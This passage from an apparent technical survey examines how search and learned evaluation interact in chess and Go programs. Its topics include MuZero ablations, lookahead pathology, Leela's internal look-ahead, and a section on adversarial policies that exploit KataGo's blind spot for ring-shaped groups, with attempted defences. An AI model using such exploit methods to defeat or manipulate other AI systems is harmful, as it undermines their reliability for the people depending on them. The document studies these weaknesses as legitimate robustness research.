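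*CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess transformer that follows written instructions about style, rates Ruoss's models against Stockfish and gets quite different figures from the original tournament. The 9-million-parameter model is rated 2403 instead of 2025, the 136-million one 2584 instead of 2259, and the 270-million one 2505 instead of 2299. Even the order changes, with the 136-million model now above the 270-million one, so a searchless rating should always come with its pool of opponents. The same applies to comparisons with full engines. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rate engines against each other, had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. Subtracting 2895 from either figure would mix two scales.

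*CHSM8* also shows a good network without search beating a weaker one with search. Search raised the rating of ChessLFM, a 231-million-parameter model, by about 310 Elo, from 1687 to 2001, but took about 30 times as much time per move. In matches against ChessLFM with search, two of the CHSM8 models were still about 50 to 70 Elo stronger, although they ran their network only once per move.

The AlphaZero and Leela networks learned from the visit counts of searches, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's scores, which also come from search. For these networks, the experiments therefore measure what searching during the game adds to whatever the network had already learned from earlier searches.

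### Positions where the network alone fails

Forced mates give a more direct test than ratings because the answer is known. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested Leela's transformer without search on positions with a forced mate. At every step, the network had to choose a move that kept the mate forced.

| Moves to mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
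| 5 | 58.0% |

The network solves a smaller share of longer mates mainly because the early moves are harder to find, since their point only becomes clear several moves later. Having more moves to get right explains very little of the decline. If the network found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would still solve more than 99% of the five-move mates. An outer search can play out the early moves and reach the mate.

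Tablebases also list the correct result for every endgame position with very few pieces, so researchers can count moves that throw away a win or a draw. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, reports these counts for millions of positions with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made such a mistake in about 1.5% of winning positions and 1.7% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.3% and 1.1%. The rates varied widely with the pieces on the board. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, Stockfish went wrong 9.6% of the time and Leela 4.6%, while neither made any mistakes in drawn positions with a queen against a bare king.

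Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions in four sets of endgames where their results had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed. The study used a setting that limits Stockfish's strength to 2850, so Stockfish's error rates don't describe the engine at full strength. But the improvement from so little search shows that looking a few moves ahead could easily correct many of the networks' mistakes.

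### Plaskett's Puzzle

Sometimes the network also directs the search toward the wrong moves. Plaskett's Puzzle is an endgame position that the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White wins with a long sequence that starts with a knight check and sacrifices that knight on the third move. White is already behind in material, so the sacrifice looks terrible unless the player sees the checkmate at the end.

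Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the position to Stockfish 14 and Leela. The original puzzle contains a mistake that lets Black escape mate, so they also used a corrected version with one knight moved. On an ordinary desktop processor, Stockfish found the forced mate in 15 after about 24 minutes and 1.9 billion positions. Earlier in its search of the original version, it had rated White almost three pawns worse off and didn't have the winning move among its top five.

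Leela searched 60 million positions of the corrected version and didn't find the win. It spent 92.5% of them on lines that began with a capture and 7.4% on lines that began with the winning knight check. Its prior for the check was also 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for the capture. A prior of 7.4% is easily high enough for a move to get visits, so the prior was only part of the problem. The check kept getting few visits because the network rated the positions after it as lost, and the search could correct those ratings only by reaching the mate.

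When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point, so Leela's network still guided its search far more efficiently through most of the solution. In the failed attempt, Leela had searched about 4.4 million positions in lines after the check. It may therefore have been fairly close to finding the mate, although a search that starts after the first move won't spread its visits in exactly the same way.

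To compare the two engines fairly, Maharaj and colleagues used their speeds in a major engine tournament, where Stockfish examines about 1,000 positions for each one that Leela does. By that standard, Leela had about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish in this test and still failed. The researchers concluded that a broad and efficient search may be safer for such puzzles.

The test uses one famous position, chosen because it's unusually difficult, and engines from 2021. Stockfish 14 also had a neural network, so the test compares an engine that examines a huge number of positions using a fast evaluation with one that examines far fewer using a slower evaluation, rather than search with learning. Stockfish's shortcuts probably slowed it down as well. Maharaj and colleagues think the knight sacrifice was near the end of its move list, so late move reductions made it search that move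 less deeply. But Stockfish kept deepening its search of unpromising moves, which eventually led it to the mate.

### MuZero with parts of its planning removed

MuZero uses search during training, to choose moves and to produce the policy's training targets, and again in final play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes.

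They used eight tasks: Go on a small 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man and three simulated control problems, including Acrobot, in which the program has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. They trained each version ten times per task and scaled the results so that an untrained network scored 0% and the full version of MuZero 100%.

| Search for training targets | Search to choose moves in training | Search in final play | Median strength |
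|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

A program that searched throughout training but not during play kept about 90% of MuZero's performance, so most of the benefit of search came from using it to train the network. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching just two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

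Results varied widely around the median. Search in final play made little difference in most of the eight tasks but was crucial in Acrobot and Go. Chess wasn't tested, but it is probably like Go in this respect, since Braun's network gained 1,593 points from search. Applying the 90% figure to chess engines would therefore be a mistake.

More search didn't always help MuZero. When Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained programs up to 625 simulations per move, far more than most had used in training, the median result was 4.7 percentage points below the normal version. They suspected that small errors in the learned world model built up over longer sequences. But when they replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, most tasks improved only slightly, with a median gain of about 2 points over the normal version.

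They then replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in order without using the policy prior. Any amount of this search made performance drop sharply, even with the exact simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five steps of search are enough to try each one and pick the action with the highest value. Choosing actions this way performed much worse than playing the action with the highest probability under the policy.

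With a perfect simulator, the world model can't be responsible for the collapse. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to a value function that was less accurate after actions the policy would rarely choose. MuZero had seen few such situations in training, so some bad actions got values that were much too high. A breadth-first search tries every action and picks the one with the highest value, so it is very likely to choose one of these overvalued actions. The normal search mostly avoids them because the prior steers it towards familiar actions.

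*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in the world model. The researchers trained 80 MuZero programs on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the program would actually have received. The errors tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose.

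To test the model by itself, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of each leaf by playing random actions inside the model. They ran this search with the learned policy prior and with a uniform one. With the uniform prior, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the exact rules.

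With the learned prior, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though using the exact rules instead of the learned model allowed a much larger improvement. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone. So besides saving time, MuZero's prior keeps the search in the part of the game where the model makes fewer mistakes, which limits how far the search can improve on the policy.

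Hamrick and colleagues found that search gave only a small benefit in final play, but they measured programs near the end of training, when a policy may already have learned most of what a search could find. In He and colleagues' normal MuZero programs, which kept the value network, search was substantially better than the policy alone throughout training. He and colleagues also cite later work by Danihelka and colleagues, who improved the planning method and got strong results in Go with only two or four simulations per move, so even a small search can be important in a task.

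### Shares of strength and reasons for a move

The share of a program's strength that seems to come from search depends on which part the researcher removes first. Braun's program loses almost 1,600 points without its search. It would presumably also lose most of its strength if we kept the search and replaced the network with random numbers. Each part would then seem to account for most of the strength, and the two shares would add up to far more than 100%. For the same reason, the MuZero table doesn't show that search is responsible for about 10% of the finished program's behaviour.

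A rating also depends on the results of whole games, and one bad move can lose a game that a player has otherwise handled perfectly. Two programs could therefore agree on almost every move and still be hundreds of points apart. A drop in rating can also hide an improvement at finding tactics. *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained one version of Leela's network only on puzzles. The network solved 96.8% of a large set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, but became about 258 Elo weaker in games.

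There may be no sensible way to divide the credit for a single move between the search and the learned evaluation. Suppose the move a network rates highest wins a pawn, but the search finds a strong reply and the program plays something safer. Without the search, the program would have taken the pawn. Even with the search, it would have taken the pawn if the evaluation had given a higher score to the position after the reply. Explaining the move therefore requires knowing both which reply the search found and why the network gave the resulting position a low score.

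In another position, the move the network rates highest might already be the best one, so switching off the search would change nothing. But the network may rate that move highest only because thousands of searches during training found that it worked. An experiment that switches off the search in the finished program would not measure this contribution.

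## When more search does not correct a wrong evaluation

A search of only 400 positions corrected many of the endgame mistakes that Leela's and Stockfish's networks made without search. But Leela searched 60 million positions in Plaskett's Puzzle without finding the win, and MuZero played worse when its search tried every action. Whether more search helps depends on the kind of errors the evaluation makes and how the search combines the scores.

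### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose a program is choosing among ten equally good moves, and its evaluation scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The program picks the move with the highest score, which usually has a large positive error. On average, that move is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations, or about 2.5 if there are 100 moves. If every move is really worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation is 0.1, the highest score will average about 0.65 with ten moves and 0.75 with 100.

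This does no harm if the moves really are equally good, but it leads to bad choices when the evaluation is less reliable for some moves than for others. Suppose one familiar move has a true value of 0.6, and the network scores it exactly. Another 20 unfamiliar moves each have a true value of 0.4, and the network's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that at least one of the 20 scores above 0.6 is about 97%, and the highest of them scores 0.77 on average. The program will nearly always play one of these worse moves because of its higher score. This is how Hamrick and colleagues explained MuZero's collapse under breadth-first search.

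In minimax, the opponent's choice has the same effect in the other direction. If a move leaves 30 replies, the lowest of their scores is on average about two standard deviations too low. The drop is smaller when there are fewer replies, which produces the mobility effect behind Beal and Smith's results with random scores.

Monte Carlo tree search partly corrects overrated moves because it visits them more often, and each visit evaluates another position further down. If the errors in those evaluations are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 evaluations has a standard error of about 0.02. The move's estimated value drops to roughly what it should be, and the search shifts to other moves. So overrating through selection is mainly a problem for shallow searches, unless the errors further down are correlated.

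### How errors grow on the way up the tree

Errors can also grow as the search passes scores back. Suppose a game has no draws and every position has two legal moves. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. The evaluation labels each leaf "won" or "lost" and is wrong 10% of the time.

If both moves lead to positions the opponent wins, the player to move is lost. The program gets this wrong if it mislabels either leaf, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If both moves lead to positions the opponent loses, the program is wrong only if it mislabels both leaves, which happens with probability 1%.

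The result over many levels depends on how often a player has only one good move. The table repeats the calculation for two extreme games, one where every won position has exactly one winning move and one where every move from a won position wins.

| Half-moves searched | One winning move: error in won / lost positions | Every move wins: error in won / lost positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
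| 2 | 17% / 17% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| 4 | 27% / 26% | 0.5% / 0.1% |
| 8 | 48% / 39% | under 0.01% |

After searching eight half-moves ahead, the program in the first game is only slightly better than a coin toss, although it could have been right 90% of the time without searching. In the second game its errors disappear, but no choice matters in that game. Real games are somewhere between the two.

Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered this effect, called *game-tree pathology* or lookahead pathology, in the early 1980s. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, written in the 1980s, Abramson (2013) describes the underlying problem in statistical terms. A program should estimate the minimax value of a position, but it computes the minimax of many estimates, which is generally a different value.

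The standard example is Pearl's board-splitting game, which starts with a square board filled at random with ones and zeros. One player splits the board vertically and keeps one strip, then the other splits that strip horizontally and keeps one piece, and so on until a single square is left. The player who splits horizontally wins if that square contains a one. Counting the ones on the remaining board is a fairly accurate evaluation, and it gets more accurate as the board shrinks. But if the board is large enough, a program that uses this count makes worse choices when it searches further ahead.

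Chess programs got stronger with every increase in depth, so researchers looked for a property of chess that board splitting lacks. Nau proposed that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other, whereas each strip in board splitting is drawn at random independently of the others. A player who is a rook ahead in chess is usually still a rook ahead after most pairs of moves, so a winning position tends to have several winning continuations, and the program would have to misjudge all of them to mistake the position for a loss.

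According to Abramson, Pearl showed that an evaluation has to become over 50% more accurate with each additional level to avoid pathology, which few evaluations do. But Pearl also pointed to games that end early. Chess has many early endings, such as checkmates, and their scores are exact. A deeper search finds more of them, which can make up for the errors added as scores are passed up the tree.

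Abramson tested Pearl's idea by changing only the evaluation. The new version still counted ones but also recognised some forced wins, such as a board with a complete row of ones. Each setting used 100 random games. Deeper search had led to worse play in some settings with the plain count, and the new evaluation fixed this in all of them. It also helped on a smaller board where deeper search had not hurt play. A player that searched 10 of that game's 12 levels on the first turn won 90 games with the new evaluation and 66 with the plain count.

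Later work by Nau and others combined these explanations. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), summarising this work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, report that pathology is worst in games with many legal moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation that can return only a few different scores. Pathology was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in certain parts of chess and some variants of the board game kalah.

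Nguyen and Ramanujan then tested whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They generated artificial games with a setting called the *critical rate*, the probability that a move other than the one guaranteed winning move gives up the win. At a rate of 1, every won position has a single winning move, as in the first game in the table. They ran the search without a policy prior on 500 games per setting, with 10 to 100,000 visits, and drew the leaf scores from the distribution of Stockfish's evaluations in won and lost chess positions.

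At a critical rate of 1, more visits made the choices worse in every version tested. At 0.9, this happened mostly in games with many legal moves and when the search spread its visits widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened.

They also proved that the problem can occur even with a perfect evaluation. A Monte Carlo search averages over all the positions it visits, including those that follow mistakes by either side. If every won position has one winning move and one losing move, then far enough down the tree, about two-thirds of the positions where the program is to move are won, whether its first move was right or wrong. A search that spreads its visits evenly therefore can't distinguish the two moves. The proof requires an extreme setting of the constant that controls exploration (about 330 for a search of 100 visits, compared with typical values near 1), but in the experiments the problem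 also occurred at ordinary settings.

Chess itself has high critical rates. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge several samples of about 20,000 positions each. In 40–50% of positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move gave the opponent the advantage. Braun's program still gained strength up to 100,000 searches per move, although rates this high should make chess pathological. One reason is that Nguyen and Ramanujan counted any advantage, however small, as a win. Another is probably that the artificial games drew the error for each position independently, whereas a bad move in chess usually loses something the evaluation can detect, such as a piece, and the loss is still visible in nearly all the positions that follow. The policy prior also keeps AlphaZero-style programs from spreading their visits evenly.

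### When every leaf has the same error

Similarity between neighbouring positions protects chess programs from pathology, but it also means that their errors are similar. If each leaf score has an error with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of n scores has an error of

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors at different leaves are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging 100 leaves reduces the error to a tenth of a single leaf's. With ρ = 0.5, the error falls only to 71%, and averaging a million leaves would hardly reduce it further. If the network misjudges every position in some region of the game in the same way, a search that stays inside that region will not correct the mistake.

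The clearest known case is in KataGo, a Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it treats the group as safe and plays elsewhere until the attacker captures it, which decides the game.

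For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the game is irreversibly lost.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
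| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

In the first two rows, KataGo had an extra rule against passing too early. The rule completely stopped an earlier attacker that had won by luring KataGo into passing while behind, but it made little difference to the ring attack, which won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits without the rule. KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. Increasing the search about 2,400 times, to ten million visits, reduced the attacker's win rate by only a quarter. That much search takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

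The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is not a strong Go player and loses to human amateurs. Training an attacker is itself a form of selection, because it finds some of the reachable positions that KataGo overrates the most. Ordinary matches between strong programs rarely reach such positions, so KataGo's strength rating hardly reflects the weakness.

People can use the weakness too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without computer help. The same player won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start. KataGo had 20 seconds per move,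 and the last game had no major fight, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* in the newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026).

Millions of visits can fail to reveal the danger because the search detects that the ring is doomed only by reaching positions where the attacker has captured it or is about to. Suppose the capture takes five more moves by the attacker, and KataGo's search gives each of them 5% of the visits at its turn, because the network evaluates the group as safe and assigns low priors to attacking it. Only one visit in 3.2 million would then follow the whole sequence. A search of 4,096 visits would almost certainly miss it, and one of 10 million would follow it about three times. These numbers are made up, and a real search shifts its visits as results come in. But a low prior can keep the search from reaching the positions that would correct the wrong value, and because every position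 before the capture returns a score near 99%, those results don't direct more visits to that line.

KataGo's developer explained the origin of the blind spot in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks. Fights between large groups in Go vary enormously with the size of each group, the empty points around it, the shapes inside it and other factors. Self-play covers the normal variations fairly well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns about other groups doesn't carry over to rings well enough. As a result, the network has many separate flaws, including in some positions that humans find simple. An attacker usually finds one or two of these flaws and keeps using them.

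This is what one would expect if the network's knowledge of which groups are safe consists of many special cases. A human beginner can apply the rule "a ring can be surrounded like any other group" to rings of every size. If KataGo's network had learned such a rule, its ability to judge ordinary groups would extend to rings. Researchers have compared the network's internal activations on positions with and without a ring, but have not yet worked out which computation goes wrong.

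### Three attempts to remove the blind spot

After the attack became known, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a network trained this way, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a May 2023 network, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

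Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two others. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They wanted to know whether the convolutional design made it hard to recognise that a large ring is a single connected group.

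| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers used rings, but with differences in details such as the ring's size and the shape of the group inside it. Humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one could still fail on the next. The May 2024 network had even trained on positions from the attackers that beat its predecessor.

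The transformer's result largely rules out convolution as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since nothing in training against copies of itself leads a program to explore situations that both copies avoid. A mixed design may do somewhat better. *ResTNet* (2024) alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks and reports a much lower success rate for the ring attack than the 70% before the change, but Tseng and colleagues describe this network as still vulnerable.

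The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attacker takes little computing power compared with training a new attacker, so they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. In their nine rounds, though, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo.

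KataGo has become stronger since then. Its training page lists new top networks from March and April 2026, and the project has collected more than 95 million training games. In summer 2026 its developers also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. These claims are about normal games, and there seem to be no published tests of the 2026 networks against newly trained attackers. Tseng's experiment gives little reason to think a transformer alone would solve the problem.

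### Why self-play leaves some errors in place

Self-play corrects the evaluation only in the kinds of positions that occur in its games. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives a chess example with a Leela network. In a balanced position, White can make a tempting pawn move that loses. The network scores the resulting position at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to +1, or almost exactly equal, when the correct score is about −0.82. One move later, its score is −0.34. An ordinary search is deep enough to avoid the pawn move, so the misjudged position doesn't occur in the training games and the network's error isn't corrected.

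Joshi's alternative search is designed to steer towards such positions. After a few visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it stops improving the opponent's replies and keeps choosing them in the proportions found so far. The program then prefers moves that a short search by the opponent would answer badly. Joshi expects training on these games to repair more of the network's errors, but has not yet trained a network this way.

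The same method showed that more search also hurts in queen-odds chess, where the stronger side starts without its queen. Joshi measured how often Leela won against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The decline in the middle column need not come from a wrong evaluation. Without a queen, Leela is lost against perfect replies, and a longer search confirms this with more certainty for every move. To win, it has to choose moves that its actual opponent will probably answer badly, but the longer an ordinary search runs, the more it rules out bad answers. More search therefore improves Leela's estimate of the result against a perfect opponent rather than the one it is playing.

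Small games with known solutions show how much can go wrong in training. Kong, Ram and Yu (*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, 2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, together with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. The researchers then used an exact solver to check the moves in 60 self-play games for each setting.

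| Game | Optimal moves | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |

In both versions of Chomp, the first move was a mistake in every game, and the programs became reliable only late in the game, when few squares remained. On square boards of almost the same size, sample games contained no mistakes. Square Chomp has a short winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirror whatever the opponent does. Nobody knows a comparable rule for large rectangular boards. The program may not have learned the mirror rule itself, but its mistakes in these games came on boards with no known compact solution.

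Kong and colleagues argue that the errors sustain themselves. In 14% of the lost Connect Four positions, the player who should have lost won because the opponent also made mistakes, and training then labeled these positions as wins. When the researchers added the solver's best moves to the training data, the program played all 60 games of 10 × 11 Chomp perfectly but still made mistakes in Connect Four. They didn't vary the amount of search, so a much longer search might have found many of the right moves in games this small.

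A program can also choose the right moves while its evaluation is badly wrong. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found many positions in which AlphaZero's policy and value outputs contradict each other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows examples where the policy picks the winning move but the value predicts a loss. This is possible because choosing a move only requires comparing it with the others. If the network scores every move 0.5 too low, the best move still has the highest score.

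The wrong value matters when the search compares such a position with one it judges correctly. The search may then reject a winning line because it judges the final position lost, even though the program would play well from there. Something similar happened to Leela in Plaskett's Puzzle, where it found the mate only after the researchers played the first move for it. Grupen and colleagues changed the training method and reduced the disagreement between the two outputs by up to 76%, so at least part of this problem comes from how AlphaZero trains rather than from the games.

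### Errors that search can repair

Some of the attacks on KataGo fail against a longer search. After their nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from an early starting point. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096. They also found a "gift" attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and became much less effective with more search. KataGo's developer points out that the mistake is only two or three moves deep.

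Go problems show a successful repair in more detail. In a life-and-death problem, one player has to save a group of stones and the other tries to capture it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that combines a small AlphaZero-style network with a specialised search. When the search proves that a group lives, it also works out which part of the board the proof depends on. It can then ignore the opponent's moves elsewhere and reuse the proof in other positions that look the same in that area.

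In one classic problem, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner. After White's correct first move, the network gave Black a value of 0.99, meaning Black was almost certain to succeed. The search eventually lowered this to −0.95. In another problem, the solution requires letting the opponent capture some stones and then playing back into the space they leave. The network again gave 0.99 to the wrong side. Shih and colleagues suspect that such patterns were too rare in the network's training data. KataGo's developer explains the rings in much the same way.

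The search had several advantages here that KataGo lacked. The network gave White's sacrifice a prior of 11%, the second highest on the board, so the search tried it early. The fight involved a small area, and many lines ended in a position where the group was provably alive, which gave the search an exact result to counter the network's evaluation of 0.99. The program also had to keep searching until it found a proof. In an ordinary game, KataGo can play any move that seems to win, and in the ring positions almost every move seems to win.

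Even so, the repairs took a lot of search. A version of the program that could reuse results only when the entire board matched needed about 251,000 positions to solve the sacrifice problem, while the version with local patterns needed about 23,000. In a different problem, the first version spent some 300,000 positions on an inferior move with a prior of 24% before finding the solution, a move with a prior of 13%. The version with local patterns solved 83 of the 106 problems within five minutes. Shih and colleagues chose their detailed examples from those 83, so the examples don't show how often repairs succeed.

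In these cases, search corrects a wrong evaluation if its budget is large enough to reach a position where the error becomes visible, and if the prior gives enough visits to the moves that lead there. The error becomes visible when the rules determine the result, as in checkmate, or when the evaluation is right again, as it is once KataGo's ring is about to be captured. The budget appears in the program's settings, but the trained network determines how far the error extends and which moves the prior gives too few visits. Two copies of KataGo with different networks can therefore differ in which mistakes their search can correct, even with the same search code and number of visits.

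## Look-ahead and learned preferences inside a single chess network

The experiments described so far relied on search and evaluation being separate programs. If Leela's network looks ahead with the outer search switched off, it does so with the same weights that hold its chess knowledge. Researchers then have to find the look-ahead inside the network before they can measure how much it affects the move.

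### Traces of future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. A network can solve many of these by recognising a familiar pattern, so the researchers used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, to filter out the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and the small network gave each at most 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

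In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count the moves of both sides, so the rook move is the third. Since Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for every square, they guessed that it might store information about the rook move in the numbers for h4.

They tested this with activation patching, copying part of a network's internal state from one position into its run on another. They first changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked for a reason the small network missed. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced its internal state for one square, after one layer, with the state from the changed puzzle. If this made the correct move much less likely, Leela's choice of that move depended on information stored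 on that square.

Patching the third move's destination had a large effect. After layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive of the other squares averaged a drop of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's destination mattered most in late layers. Information seems to travel from the changed square to the third move's destination, and from there to the first move's destination.

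Jenner and colleagues also found a route for the last step, in which information moves from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Each attention head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information flows between them. In head 12 of layer 12, the researchers set to zero only the weight for this route, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 (a drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% to 18%). Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

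Another 78 of the network's 360 heads roughly follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would be standing on the third move's destination square and blocked the information they pass on from that square. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. These heads probably help the network compute what the piece could do from its future square.

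Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that extracts one kind of information from a network's internal state. After layer 12, it identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The results are strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single weight in head 12 mattered less than the rest of the head. In a post about the paper, Jenner says that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

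### One line or several

A network can look ahead without searching, that is, without comparing alternative lines of play. According to Jenner's post, it could consider one promising line and, if that line fails, choose a move that generally looks safe. Jenner suspects that Leela's network does sometimes compare lines, but the paper's experiments couldn't show this because they used puzzles with only one good line. Jenner also considers it unlikely that the network explicitly represents winning as its goal. The results couldn't distinguish a network that plays to win from one that pursues something closely correlated with winning.

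*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. Patching the destination of the fifth move (the player's third) affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe could sometimes identify the seventh move's destination. Its accuracy was low but above that of a probe on a random network, and Cruz thinks seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

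The type of puzzle made a big difference here too. Head 12 in layer 12 was most important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that don't. Head 12 responds most when a piece moves to a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player's next move goes somewhere else. It seems to do this whether the sequence starts with the first move of the line or a later one. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths rather than having a separate rule for each.

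To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, A and B, to which the network gave about half the probability each. Patching the destination of the third move in B's line often made the network more likely to play A, and patching the same point in A's line often made it more likely to play B, so both lines influence the choice.

This is at most a very small search. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens B strengthens A. The result is consistent with the network following one line for each candidate move, scoring each candidate and picking the higher one. A chess search also has to compare the opponent's replies to the same move, and there is little evidence that the network does this. Probes could read the opponent's moves from the network's state, but patching the destination squares of those moves had no significant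 direct effect in any type of puzzle where they were distinct from the player's.

### Look-ahead or memorised combinations

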